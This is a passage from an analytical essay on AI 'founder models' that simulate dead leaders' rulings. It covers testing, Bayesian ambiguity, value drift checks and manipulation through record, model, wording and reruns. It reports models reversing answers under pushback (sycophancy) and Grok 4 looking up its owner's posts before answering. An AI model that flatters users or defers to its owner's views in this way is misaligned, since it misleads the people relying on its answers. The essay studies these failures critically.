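The 174 applications on which both were right or both were wrong don't help show which is better. Of the other 26, the founder model won 16 and lost 10. If the founder's papers added nothing, each of those 26 would be like a coin toss, and a fair coin tossed 26 times comes up heads at least 16 times about 16% of the time. A gain this size could easily be luck. The founder model would have had to win 18 for that chance to fall below 5%. If the trust could hold back 600 decisions and the rates stayed the same, the founder model would win 48 and lose 30, and luck alone would produce a result at least that good only about 3% of the time. Few founders left enough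 decisions to spare 600 for testing, since those can't be used to build the model.

The 10 losses deserve as much attention as the 16 wins, because in the losses the founder's papers turned a right answer into a wrong one. A historian who reads all 26 cases may find a pattern in the losses. For example, the model may have kept applying a rule that the founder dropped in middle age, which the builder can fix by giving more weight to later papers. But the same 200 applications are no longer a fair test of the model after that, since the fix came from looking at them. A builder who tries ten versions of a model will also usually find one that beats the baseline by luck. The tester should therefore keep a second batch of rulings that nobody sees until the builder has finished, and use it once.

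## Putting cases to the model that the founder never faced

Suppose the trust's founder model also beats its baseline on the second batch of rulings. The trustees want its help with applications the founder never saw, such as one to pay for AI tutors. They already have hundreds of the founder's rulings on village libraries, and they usually disagree about a new application because nothing in the files is much like it. The test score is weak evidence of how the model would judge such applications. The tester drew the held-back rulings from the same files as the rest, so they involve the same kinds of applicant in the same decades.

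Models can perform much worse on new material. One of the survey models that Ahn and colleagues examined lost about nine-tenths of its already small success when tested on studies outside its training set. Part of the reason may be that models repeat a person's past instead of reasoning from it. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) built a digital twin of each person in a call from that person's other calls, had the two twins talk, and compared how much each twin liked the other with what the real people had reported. Across 355 pairs, the twins did not reliably show who liked whom more. They echoed the rating history in their instructions instead of weighing it, though adding a component trained to judge the conversations helped predict how well a pair got on. A founder model with this habit would reject the AI tutors because the founder rejected most things.

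### Two rules that fit the same rulings

A long and accurate record can still leave a new question open. In an invented example, the founder of a state banned foreign newspapers and radio but let people receive foreign books and letters, and he did not record his reasons. His successors want to know whether he would have banned foreign chatbots.

At least two rules fit everything he did. He may have banned anything that brought foreign news into the country within days, or anything that put the same foreign words in front of a crowd at once. Both rules would allow letters, which took weeks to arrive and had one reader each, and books, which took months and which people read at different times.

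| | Newspapers | Radio | Books | Letters | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's ruling | Banned | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | None |
| Speed rule | Banned | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Audience rule | Banned | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The speed rule bans a chatbot because it can report this morning's news, but the audience rule allows it because it answers each person privately.

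Say the model starts at 60% for the speed rule and 40% for the audience rule. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in, multiplies each starting probability by how likely the evidence would be if that rule were the true one. The founder's four rulings are certain under both rules, so the probability of the speed rule becomes

(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6.

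The record doesn't change the model's odds between the two rules. Fifty more bans on foreign newspapers would not help, because both rules predict those too. Allowing for lapses makes no difference either. If the founder followed his own rule only 95% of the time, the four rulings would have a probability of about 81% under each rule, so they would still favor neither.

Testing on held-back rulings will not reveal the problem. If the tester hides the radio ban, a model that follows one rule and a model that follows the other will both predict it, but they will give opposite answers about chatbots.

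Now suppose an archivist finds a fifth ruling. The founder also banned a foreign telegraph service that sent each subscriber private answers to questions about the day's events. If he followed the speed rule, a ban was 90% likely. If he followed the audience rule, it was only 30% likely, since he would have needed some other reason, such as the cost. The ruling is therefore three times likelier under the speed rule, whose probability rises to

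(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.66 ≈ 0.82.

One ruling on an odd case shifted the probabilities between the two rules, which fifty newspaper bans could not do. The result still depends on the starting point, since a model that began at 30% for the speed rule would end at about 56% after the same discovery. The factor of three came from the founder, but the initial 30% or 60% came from another source. Real records also leave more than two candidate rules. For example, the founder may have banned whatever his censors could not inspect before it reached the public, which fits the first four rulings just as well.

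In practice, an answer is interpretation to the extent that something the founder wrote, said or did favours it over the alternatives, and extrapolation to the extent that it depends on the model's starting point. The 60% answer is all extrapolation, and the 82% answer is a mixture. A tester can estimate the mixture by putting the same question to the model with and without the founder's papers. If the answers are the same, the papers did not supply them. This test works less well for someone as famous as Madison, because the general model has already been trained on his papers.

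A language model's earlier training acts as an implicit starting probability. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on different sets of documents about the values they were supposed to have, then trained both on the same examples of how to behave. In one illustration, both sets of documents covered preferences about cheese, and one set explained them by a concern for affordability. The two models ended up with different values. The paper explains this by the hypothesis that examples of behaviour do not determine which general principle a model should learn from them. A founder's rulings are also examples of behaviour, and biographies and written profiles correspond to the earlier documents. Two builders who use the same rulings but different biographies could therefore produce simulated founders who agree about every old case and disagree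 about the new one.

### Where a founder's reasoning runs out

The law professor Larry Kramer (2003) drew a similar boundary for human readers in *On Finding (and Losing) Our Origins*. He thinks historians can understand quite well how the founders saw and solved their own problems, but he describes originalism as asking how they would have solved ours. He compares this to choosing a colour. Someone who picks green to go on a blue background has not said what should go on a red one, and anyone who answers "green" for the red background has made up a new rule.

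His main example is the common law, the law that judges develop through their decisions. The founding generation refused to let federal judges punish common-law crimes but accepted that they could apply the common law in private disputes. Eighteenth-century lawyers saw this as consistent because they thought of the common law as a shared set of principles that judges everywhere were working out together. By the late nineteenth century, lawyers had come to see it as law made by the judges of a particular state. In *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), the Supreme Court ended federal judges' general role in it, partly on the ground that the founders had never allowed it, a claim that historians later showed was wrong.

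Kramer then asks what a judge who knew the history should have done in 1938, when the idea the founders relied on had disappeared. A simulation could try to guess how the founders would have answered. Jefferson and Madison would probably have agreed with the Court if someone had explained the modern idea to them in 1799. Madison is harder to predict in 1787, when he was helping to write the Constitution and had a low opinion of the states. Hamilton and Washington acted throughout the 1790s as if the federal government had adopted the common law. So a builder who wants an answer has to choose a founder, a year and an explanation of modern law, and Kramer concludes that "the choice is ours, not theirs".

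That conclusion is a little too strong. The founder's telegraph ruling did give the successors a reason to expect a ban on chatbots. A founder's reasoning can apply to cases the founder never faced, but the evidence gradually weakens as those cases become less like the ones the founder did face. Kramer is right that it often runs out well before the modern question.

### Briefing the founder

Before asking a simulated founder for a ruling on chatbots, someone has to explain what they are, and a model trained only on old text needs a great deal of explanation. Luo and colleagues measured how well ten models predict text from before and after their cutoff dates. They used bits per byte, roughly the information a model still lacks about each character, so lower is better. All ten did worse on the later text, with the figure rising by 30% for TypewriterLM, 41% for Talkie, and 42% for Llama 3.1,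 a modern model with a 2023 cutoff. A general commercial model has the opposite problem, because its training data already includes information about chatbots and modern opinions of them.

Even a model that consistently applies one rule can give either answer, depending on which true facts are in its briefing. The audience rule, for example, bans whatever puts the same foreign words in front of a crowd at once. If the model is told that a chatbot answers each person separately and in private, it will allow the chatbot. If it is told that a million people may put the same question to a single foreign system on the same day and get much the same reply, it will probably ban the chatbot.

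*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers changed the historical time in the instructions to digital twins. They warn that changing the date may also shift other assumptions that go with the period, without recreating the conditions under which people of that time formed their answers. They consider twins less defensible for judgments that belong to a particular historical situation, or that people made without knowing how things would turn out, and most founders' rulings fit both descriptions.

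In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest starting a fresh copy of the institution's stored mind whenever an unclear case comes up. A fresh copy has learned nothing that could have changed its aims, apart from whatever it has to learn to judge the case. If the world has changed a lot, however, it may have to learn a lot. Value drift is a change in what a system aims at, as opposed to a change in what it knows, and the three authors list three signs that a briefing has caused it:

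1. The original version stated its values so clearly that any sensible listener would see that the briefed copy's wishes contradict them.
2. A short but accurate summary of the briefed copy's wishes or reasoning would convince an unbriefed copy that the other had broken a rule it never wanted broken.
3. The judgment changes with the order in which the copy hears the arguments, or with some other feature of the process that the copies themselves consider irrelevant.

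For the first two signs, the proposed remedy is to have unbriefed copies question and supervise the briefed ones. The institution could also have other AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make an unbriefed copy object. For the third, it would start many copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and let them compare their conclusions and advise on how to brief further copies. The three authors think this would greatly reduce the arbitrariness but might not remove it.

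The real Madison would have failed the first two checks. He spoke against a national bank in 1791 and signed a bank charter in 1816, which a sensible listener would call a contradiction. Someone in 1791 could also have described this change to him in two accurate ways. "You will sign a bank bill because Congress has got used to banks" would probably have horrified him. "You will decide that one president should not overrule what Congress, the courts and the nation have accepted for twenty years" might well have persuaded him. A system that searches for a summary he would reject will find the first one, and with enough searching it could probably find a similar one for almost any change of mind. These two checks therefore treat reasonable learning as drift whenever someone can describe it unflatteringly.

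The checks can also miss real drift, because they assume that the unbriefed copy of the founder model already has the right values. That copy is the same language model without the extra facts, so if modern values got in through its general training, both copies will share them and the checks will not detect the drift.

Checking whether the model's answer changes with the order of the arguments is more useful, because nobody has to decide first which changes of mind are legitimate. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the theory that a person should value whatever a better-informed version of that person would value. He thinks that two versions of him could learn all the same things in a different order and end up with very different values. If that is true of living people, a founder model whose answer depends on the order may still be accurate,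 because the founder's answer might have depended on it too.

Carlsmith also describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel may call it brainwashing, but will call it an insight after reading it. One test, from a discussion with Carl Shulman, treats persuasion as suspect if it would have worked regardless of its content. Carlsmith finds this too narrow, since the novel persuades through its content. A simulated founder who reads two centuries of later political argument is in the altruist's position, so asking the founder afterwards would not settle whether the change was an improvement.

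Finnveden and his co-authors do not claim to have solved this. They say their methods would reduce all kinds of change, including the change through reflection that they hope many institutions would welcome. If copies keep disagreeing, a very cautious institution could choose a safe but inferior option and keep the troublesome argument away from its AI systems in future. At the extreme, it could stop philosophical or technological progress so that no unfamiliar cases arise. That would keep the founder's values stable by keeping the simulated founder ignorant. Madison's example does not support this, because he changed his ruling on the bank after twenty years of experience.

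The distinction holds in one type of case. An essay on Law & Liberty points out that the framers often chose rules that depend on outside facts, including facts that might lead to results they would have hated. The Constitution's amendment procedure depends on what two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states want. An official who accepts an amendment that would have appalled Madison is still applying his rule. A briefing is likewise harmless when it supplies a fact that the founder's own rule depends on, such as how quickly a chatbot can pass on foreign news. Neither of the two censorship rules refers to whether citizens still approve of censorship. If news about their approval reverses the model's answer, either the model's aims have changed or the founder had a deeper purpose that is missing from the record.

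### Whether there is an answer to find

So far the difficulty has been a lack of evidence about what the founder would have ruled, but some philosophers doubt that there is always a fact to find. *Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?* (Rieger, 2017) revives W. V. Quine's scepticism about counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in circumstances that did not occur. Quine discussed what Julius Caesar would do if he commanded a modern army. One speaker may keep Caesar's ruthlessness fixed but update his weapons, and say that he would drop the atom bomb. Another may keep his knowledge of weapons fixed and say that he would bring catapults. Quine thought that the choice of which features to keep depends on the speaker's purpose. A builder who updates Madison's knowledge of rifles but not his views on militias is making the same kind of choice.

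David Lewis gave the best-known theory of counterfactuals. He used possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have gone. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true, roughly, when, of all the worlds where A happens, the ones most like ours are also worlds where C happens. Lewis admitted that "most like ours" is vague, just as it is vague whether Seattle is more like San Francisco or Los Angeles, because the answer depends on how much weight a person gives to climate, architecture or politics. He thought many counterfactuals are still definitely true or false, because every reasonable weighting gives the same result.

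Some claims about what a dead founder would have done are true. If Congress had sent Madison a second copy of the roads bill on the afternoon he vetoed the first, he would have vetoed that too. But suppose that among the worlds most like ours in which Madison considers a modern rifle, he protects it in some and not in others. On Lewis's theory, it is then false that he would have said yes and also false that he would have said no. Robert Stalnaker's rival theory selects a single closest world, and when several tie, as they do here, both statements are neither true nor false. A yes or no from the simulated Madison would therefore be untrue on either theory.

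Rieger thinks the vagueness goes deeper than Lewis and Stalnaker allowed, and that counterfactuals are unsuitable for describing a reality independent of human interests. Williamson (1988), in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, defends them against the charge that they break the principle that every statement is either true or false. His defence depends on separating two kinds of denial. For example, "It is not the case that Madison would have protected the rifle" can be true when "Madison would have refused to protect the rifle" is false. A court can therefore accept Williamson's argument and still find that neither party's claim about what Madison would have done is true.

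People rely on counterfactuals in ordinary reasoning about evidence, so extreme scepticism about them would be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that if Jones had taken arsenic, "he would have shown exactly the symptoms he's showing now", which is a reason to think that he did take it. That statement rests on well-understood facts about arsenic, and nobody has facts of that quality about how a politician would respond to something invented two centuries after his death.

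One way to get a firmer answer is to ask what an improved founder would say, one who knows everything relevant and reasons without mistakes. Doctors and families already use a version of this when a patient can no longer decide. Under the substituted judgment standard, they should choose what the patient would have chosen if competent. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, object that the standard gives families little or no guidance because it does not specify how competent to imagine the patient. A patient might refuse different treatments at forty than on the last clear day before an illness. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, finds the same problem in the theory that Carlsmith examines, which generates too many ideal selves to give definite advice.

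Carlsmith allows that the many improved selves may still agree about a lot. He doubts that many versions of himself would devote their lives to maximising helium. Nearly any informed version of Madison would likewise oppose giving the United States a king. But nobody needs to ask a founder model the questions on which these versions agree, and they probably agree less as a question gets closer to current politics.

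Researchers who build such simulations make modest claims for them. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) proposes using digital twins to estimate what would have happened under a different treatment or policy, but treats the result as a substitute for the true counterfactual. The substitute's credibility depends on how well the simulator reproduces outcomes that people can observe. For a founder model, those outcomes are the held-back rulings, so the model is again tested on cases that resemble the record. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), in which people interacted with a historical model whose cutoff is 1930, warns against treating such a model as a person sampled from the past and calls "meeting the past" a metaphor.

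### Making Madison choose

ChatGPT first answered A. J. Jacobs's question about Madison and AR-15 rifles with seven paragraphs of benefits and drawbacks. This fairly reflected the evidence, since Madison wrote about militias and never saw a semi-automatic rifle. When Jacobs insisted on a yes or no, the reply began with a warning that a definitive answer in Madison's style would be challenging and ended, "However, to simplify: No."

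Jacobs had supplied no new facts about Madison or rifles between the two replies, and had changed only the form of answer he would accept. "No" would be the most likely answer whether the program's probabilities favoured it by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1, and nobody can tell from the transcript which was the case. Asking the question fifty times in fresh conversations would have given Jacobs some idea, but the spread of answers would still have reflected ChatGPT's uncertainty more than Madison's.

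The simulated Madison answered Jacobs's other questions in the same way. It sided with the Christian baker but added that such a ruling oversimplified things. It also said that the First Amendment may protect AI-generated speech when people use or spread it, though generating it is a mechanical act. That is a sensible modern opinion with no visible connection to anything Madison wrote. When Jacobs asked whether Madison preferred boxers or briefs, it replied that he had never contemplated the choice, but perhaps briefs, because they fit more like the linen drawers of his day.

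The underwear answer is better than the rifle answer in one way. It includes a statement that the founder never faced the question and the analogy that led to the choice, so a reader can see how little supports it. The rifle answer, "No," includes neither. Newer models write far more convincing period prose than ChatGPT did in 2024, but Madison's papers still contain nothing about AR-15s.

### Human interpreters extrapolate too

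Defenders of founder models can reply that judges do the same thing and hide it better. The Harvard law professor Fallon (2021) partly supports this. He thinks that judges who claim to have found an original public meaning precise enough to settle a contested case deserve scepticism. He accepts that judges can reach definite conclusions, but thinks those are seldom simple historical facts. For Fallon the problem is conceptual, so it would remain even if historians found more documents. In his view, a judge who writes that history compels a result has usually added something to the history without marking where.

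It could be easier to check what influenced a founder model's answer than what influenced a judge's. Nobody can wipe a judge's memory and have the judge decide a case again after reading the briefs in a different order, or without having read Madison. Both tests are easy to run on a model, and they can show whether its answer depended on the order of the briefs or on Madison. In *Erie*, the justices relied on mistaken history, and nobody could check how much the mistake had affected their decision. Lawyers could have rerun a founder model with the history corrected to see whether its answer changed.

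The comparison favours the model only if outsiders can run these checks. A judge also signs the opinion and gives reasons that colleagues can attack in a dissent, as Thomas did in the video games case. Nobody signs a bare "No" in Madison's voice or gives reasons for it. The reply therefore supports using a model to expose the assumptions behind an extrapolation, but not presenting the extrapolation as the founder's ruling.

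### Many briefings, several models and the option to decline

An institution that puts a new case to a founder model should vary everything that ought not to affect the answer and publish how much the answer changes. It should write several accurate briefings, change the order of the facts, and run each version many times. It should also use more than one founder model, built on different general models and with profiles written by different historians. Letting each side in the dispute write a briefing makes it harder for one side's wording to decide the matter.

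The table below gives invented results for the chatbot question from three models, X, Y and Z, built by separate teams. Each figure is the share of 100 runs in which the model answered that the founder would have banned foreign chatbots.

| Briefing | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers are private | 22% | 35% | 58% |
| Answers include today's news | 81% | 74% | 90% |
| Both facts, privacy first | 48% | 55% | 79% |
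| Both facts, news first | 66% | 60% | 84% |

The twelve figures average 63% and range from 22% to 90%. An institution that published only the average would report that the founder would probably have banned chatbots, and would hide that range. Most of the range comes from the choice of facts, but model X's figure also crosses 50% when the same two facts swap places, which is the third sign of drift on Finnveden and his co-authors' list. Model Z's figures favour a ban whatever the briefing, so its builders should check whether this comes from the founder's papers or from the general model they started with.

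Disagreement between models can also show where a text is unclear. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 queries that forced a choice between principles in model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI ranked the principles differently, and the researchers found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities in the specifications. Comparing the answers of several founder models could reveal gaps in a constitution in the same way, which would help even people who do not want the models' rulings.

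Agreement between models is weaker evidence because AI companies train on much of the same text, so three models may agree about Madison because they all learned the same modern view of him. The range of answers from a single model also tends to be too narrow. The digital twins in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* varied much less than the people they represented, and *Chronologic* raises the possibility that compressing many documents into a model smooths out the differences between them. An institution should therefore treat the published range as a lower bound on its uncertainty.

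The institution also has to let the model decline to rule, and set the condition for accepting a ruling before anyone sees a result. For example, it might accept an answer only if all three models give the same ruling in at least 80% of runs under every briefing that includes both facts. The chatbot results fail this test because only one of the six relevant figures reaches 80%. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but choosing it in advance keeps the institution from picking one that lets a welcome answer through.

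A tester can check whether a model's confidence depends on the right evidence by deleting the telegraph ruling from the record and asking again. The probability of the speed rule should drop from about 82% to about 60%. If it stays at 82%, the confidence did not come from the ruling, even if the model cites it. A model that passes will still decline to answer most often on disputed cases, which are the ones people wanted a founder model to settle.

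When the model declines to answer, it can still be useful by listing the rules that fit the record, what each would mean for the new case, and what further evidence would distinguish them. For the chatbots, a short note would explain that the founder's rulings on newspapers, radio, books and letters fit both a rule about speed and a rule about audience, that the telegraph ban favours the speed rule, and that an archivist might look for his rulings on foreign telephone calls. His successors would then have to decide for themselves about chatbots.

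## Controlling the record, the questions and the answers

Publishing a range of answers reveals how uncertain a ruling is only if the people who run the models want it known. Suppose they don't. In the invented state whose founder banned foreign newspapers and radio, one minister now holds the archive, the founder model and the sole right to announce its rulings, and he wants to ban foreign chatbots. He can steer the ruling without forging a document or altering an answer, by choosing the papers, the model, the wording of the case and the number of attempts. Each choice will look like routine administration.

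### Choosing the papers

In the earlier example, the founder's ban on a private telegraph service raised the probability that he followed the speed rule, which forbids chatbots, from 60% to about 82%. Suppose he had allowed the telegraph service instead. On the same assumptions, that ruling was 10% likely under the speed rule and 70% likely under the audience rule, which permits chatbots, so the probability of the speed rule falls to

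(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.06 / 0.34 ≈ 0.18.

If a minister loses that sheet, the figure goes back to 60%. Everything left in the record is authentic, and the model reasons correctly from it. Outsiders would notice the loss only if the archive kept a numbered register or the telegraph company had its own copy of the ruling.

Chinese politicians competed for this kind of control after Mao Zedong died in September 1976. Within a month Hua Guofeng, the premier, had arrested the radical leaders known as the Gang of Four. Two days later the party's Central Committee ordered work on new volumes of Mao's writings, according to *Selected Works of Mao Zedong Volume V*, an article about a poster for that book. An earlier attempt had stalled in the factional fighting of the Cultural Revolution. Time's *CHINA* reported that one of the first hints of Hua's succession came in a communiqué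 that put a Politburo "headed by Comrade Hua Kuo-feng", an older spelling of his name, in charge of Mao's complete works. The party press then accused the Gang of trying to take over the editing.

Hua's claim to lead relied heavily on a note reading "With you in charge, I'm at ease", which Mao reportedly wrote for him in April 1976, when illness had made it hard for Mao to speak. People have argued about the note's authenticity ever since, and Hua's rivals quoted a different last instruction that they attributed to Mao.

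On February 7, 1977, the People's Daily and two other leading publications printed an editorial pledging that the party would uphold whatever policy decisions Mao had made and follow whatever instructions he had given. This formula became known as the Two Whatevers. Deng Xiaoping, who had lost his posts the year before with Mao's approval, rejected it in *The “Two Whatevers” Do Not Accord With Marxism* (1977). He argued that nobody could mechanically apply what Mao had said about one question, place or time to another, and that if the formula were correct, his own rehabilitation could not be justified. Two months later, in *Mao Zedong Thought Must Be Correctly Understood As An Integral Whole* (1977), he accused Lin Biao, once Mao's chosen successor, of claiming that three articles contained the whole of Mao's thought.

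Deng's objection to the formula is a good one, and it applies to any founder model that treats an old ruling as the answer to a new question. But the objection also helped him get his job back, and the phrase "an integral whole" leaves the interpreter a lot of discretion. The usual account makes the formula central to a power struggle between Hua and Deng. Teiwes and Sun (2023), in *CCP Ideology, 1976-1980*, reject that account and call the struggle imagined. If they are right, the formula may have been less of a plot than it looks, but by Deng's own reading it would still have kept him out of office.

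Hua's officials published a revised text of a speech that Mao had given in 1956. Scholars abroad could search the changes for hints about Hua's own policies, but only because they already had an unofficial copy.

Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, who led Iran's 1979 revolution, tried to control his record before his death. In 1988 he asked his son Ahmad to have his works collected and published, which became the task of an institute in Tehran. His will ends by warning that people were already attributing false statements to him and might do so more after his death. He told Iranians to accept only his recorded voice, his signed handwriting once experts had confirmed it, or what he had said on state television. No founder model's answer could meet those conditions. Ahmad's son Hassan later ran the institute, but this gave him little say in how the state used the papers. In 2016 the Guardian Council,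 which vets candidates, barred him from standing for the assembly that chooses Iran's Supreme Leader.

### Choosing the model

Even with an honest record, an official can choose the model that gives the answer he wants. The Third Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids quartering soldiers in private houses in peacetime without the owner's consent. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024), Coan and Surden describe asking ChatGPT and Claude whether it also stops a state governor from moving into someone's home. ChatGPT answered no, because governors are not soldiers, while Claude answered yes, because the amendment protects homes from the government. An official who had tried both in private could announce the answer he preferred and truthfully say that he had consulted a leading AI system.

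*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examines a more ordinary task, using models to judge the quality of answers. A model can give the same judgment across repeated runs most of the time (86% in one test at a fairly random setting) and still disagree with other models on many items. The paper warns that the choice of model may cause more error than chance does. Averaging many runs of one model removes only the error due to chance.

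A model can change while its name stays the same. Coan and Surden point out that OpenAI had released at least five versions of "GPT-4" in under two years. Nearly all chatbots also receive a system prompt, which is instructions that the company inserts before the user's question and usually does not display. Some also store facts about each user, so a judge who often asks for originalist analysis may start to get it without asking.

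One recent system shows how a powerful person's opinions can enter a model. In May 2024 the Financial Times reported that a research institute under China's internet regulator had built a chatbot trained on Xi Jinping's political philosophy and other official material. Xi is alive and can still correct it, but officials chose the texts, and after his death they or their successors would already own a founder model.

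No one has found evidence that the other case was planned. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a new model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on divisive subjects. The programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It looked up what Musk had written and answered "Israel". Willison found nothing in its system prompt that told it to do this. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that as xAI's model it should find out what the company or Musk had said. The company then changed the model's instructions.

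A simulated founder with access to a search engine could make the same inference as Grok and look up what the current leader believes the founder meant. Users noticed Grok doing this because its interface displayed its searches. An outsider who cannot see the searches would need to ask every version of the model the same questions, with and without its hidden instructions. They could then look for sudden agreement with the current leadership on questions where the record had not changed.

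### Wording the question

Coan and Surden used two cases that the U.S. Supreme Court had recently decided to test the effect of wording. They gave each case's question to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both leading models in 2024, and asked for an opinion that began with yes or no. One question was whether every ban on elective abortion before viability, the stage at which a fetus could survive outside the womb, is unconstitutional. The other was whether the Court should overrule its 2003 decision in *Grutter v. Bollinger* and stop universities from considering race in admissions.

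They asked each question under four instructions. One named no method, one asked for a liberal justice who thinks the Constitution's meaning evolves, and one asked for a justice committed to original public meaning. The last also asked for an originalist, but told the model to treat the original meaning as settled only if 75% of the public at the time would have recognised it, and otherwise to consider precedent, institutional competence and moral reasoning. The two models gave the same answer to all eight prompts.

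| Instruction | Are all pre-viability bans unconstitutional? | Overrule *Grutter*? |
|---|---|---|
| No method named | Yes | No |
| Liberal, evolving meaning | Yes | No |
| Originalist, short | No | Yes |
| Originalist, long | Yes | Yes |

So two prompts that both asked for an originalist produced opposite rulings on abortion, and the difference lay in a paragraph that few people outside a law school would think to question. (The last cell is uncertain. The article's table gives "Yes", while its text has both models sticking to precedent.)

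Coan and Surden then gave the models standard counterarguments, which they say any first-year law student could produce, and asked them to reconsider. Both models reversed themselves in all eight cases. Sycophancy is AI researchers' term for this habit of telling users what they seem to want. Coan and Surden stress that this was a simple illustration, not a robust experiment, which would have needed both parties' briefs and hundreds or thousands of runs.

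They report a fairly strong consensus among scholars that affirmative action is consistent with the original public meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment, yet originalist prompts on admissions turned the models against it. They suggest that the models had learned a correlation between originalism and conservative politics from their training text. A simulated American founder, such as Madison, could likewise pick up the politics of the people who quote him most.

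Coan and Surden call their general conclusion the law of conservation of judgment: when people remove judgment from one stage, it reappears at another. Difficult constitutional cases require somebody to make moral and political choices, and giving the case to a model moves those choices into the selection of the system, the framing of the question and the instructions about method. Coan and Surden limit the claim to hard cases, since they accept that some constitutional questions have clear answers. The claim fits founder models well, because the person who writes the prompt is in the best position to supply whatever the record lacks.

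Newer tests have found the same sensitivity on a larger scale, though not always in the strongest models. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes and asked whether ordinary English speakers would think the policy covered the loss. Each question came in nine wordings, such as "yes or no", "no or yes", and "do you disagree that John is covered?" In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model gave both answers across the nine wordings. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub full of paint cracks and ruins her walls, and her policy covers sudden leaks of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of the people who had judged the same case did.

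That count makes the models look a little worse than they were, because some of the wordings contain double negatives that confuse people too, and most of the models were small. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in about half of the disputes. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, Purushothama and colleagues found unanimous answers in only a third of all combinations. They warn that this invites "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords the question until they get the answer they want.

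A question can also be slanted without looking strange. *SWAY* (2026) tested six models on moral judgments, preferences and debates, and found that their answers shifted depending on how certain the user sounded, even though the wording added no evidence. Telling a model not to flatter the user could backfire. Meta's Llama agreed with users even more, while two Claude models overcorrected and disagreed more than they would have without the instruction. An institution therefore cannot rely on a request for impartiality to correct a slanted question.

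Whoever summarizes the facts of the case has the most room to influence the answer, because a summary has to leave things out. In *DLawBench* (2026), a test of multi-turn legal consultations, models accepted a client's account of a dispute and defended it with real legal knowledge or invented support. Stronger models are not necessarily safer, since *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) reports that larger models were worse than smaller ones at resisting misleading, official-looking material. Accuracy on its European legal questions fell from 35.7% to 14.8% as the researchers added more of this material.

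Not every kind of pressure works, though. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 U.S. federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant looked and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the human judges gave some weight to the defendant's good or bad qualities. So a moving summary would probably help the minister less than a dry one with an authoritative-looking citation to a misdated decree.

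Catching a slanted question requires asking it again from the other side. If the model answers yes to both "Would the founder have protected the public from foreign chatbots?" and "Would the founder have let citizens use foreign chatbots?", the wording determined the ruling. Outsiders can run this check only if the institution publishes the exact question and summary and gives them access to the model.

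### Running it until the answer comes

Suppose that with a fair summary the founder model answers "ban" in only 20% of runs. The minister runs it ten times in his office. Each run has an 80% chance of disappointing him, and the chance that all ten do is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The probability that he gets at least one "ban" is therefore

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

He publishes that run in full, including the reasons, and it is a genuine answer from the approved model. With fourteen runs, his chance of getting such a run is over 95%.

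Voting helps less than it seems to if the person running the simulation can also repeat the vote. If each run has a 20% chance of answering "ban" and the founder's ruling is the majority of three runs, "ban" wins a vote with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. Someone who holds ten private votes will then get at least one "ban" about 67% of the time. A majority of 101 runs would prevent this, since an answer with a 20% share would practically never win.

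He could still get a large majority by changing the model or the briefing instead of the number of runs. The invented results for models X, Y and Z covered twelve combinations of model and accurate briefing, with 100 runs each. Nine combinations had a majority for a ban and three had a majority against it. Whoever is allowed to choose the combination can therefore get a majority for either ruling.

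Switching off the randomness doesn't help much either. Developers can set a model's temperature, which controls how freely it departs from the most likely next token, to zero. This should make it give the same answer every time. The anonymous test *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had a Google model judge 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times each at temperature zero, and its verdicts varied on ten of the pairs. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had a fixed version of GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. Rerunning the same setup changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts but moved the overall score by only about one point.

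These experiments were about grading chatbots, so the percentages may not apply to a founder's rulings, but the pattern probably does, because random changes in both directions largely cancel in a total. An auditor who checks only that a founder model still gets 78% of held-back rulings right would miss that many individual rulings had changed. Yorke also found that rewriting the instructions to put accuracy first changed more outcomes than rerunning did, and again left the overall score almost unchanged.

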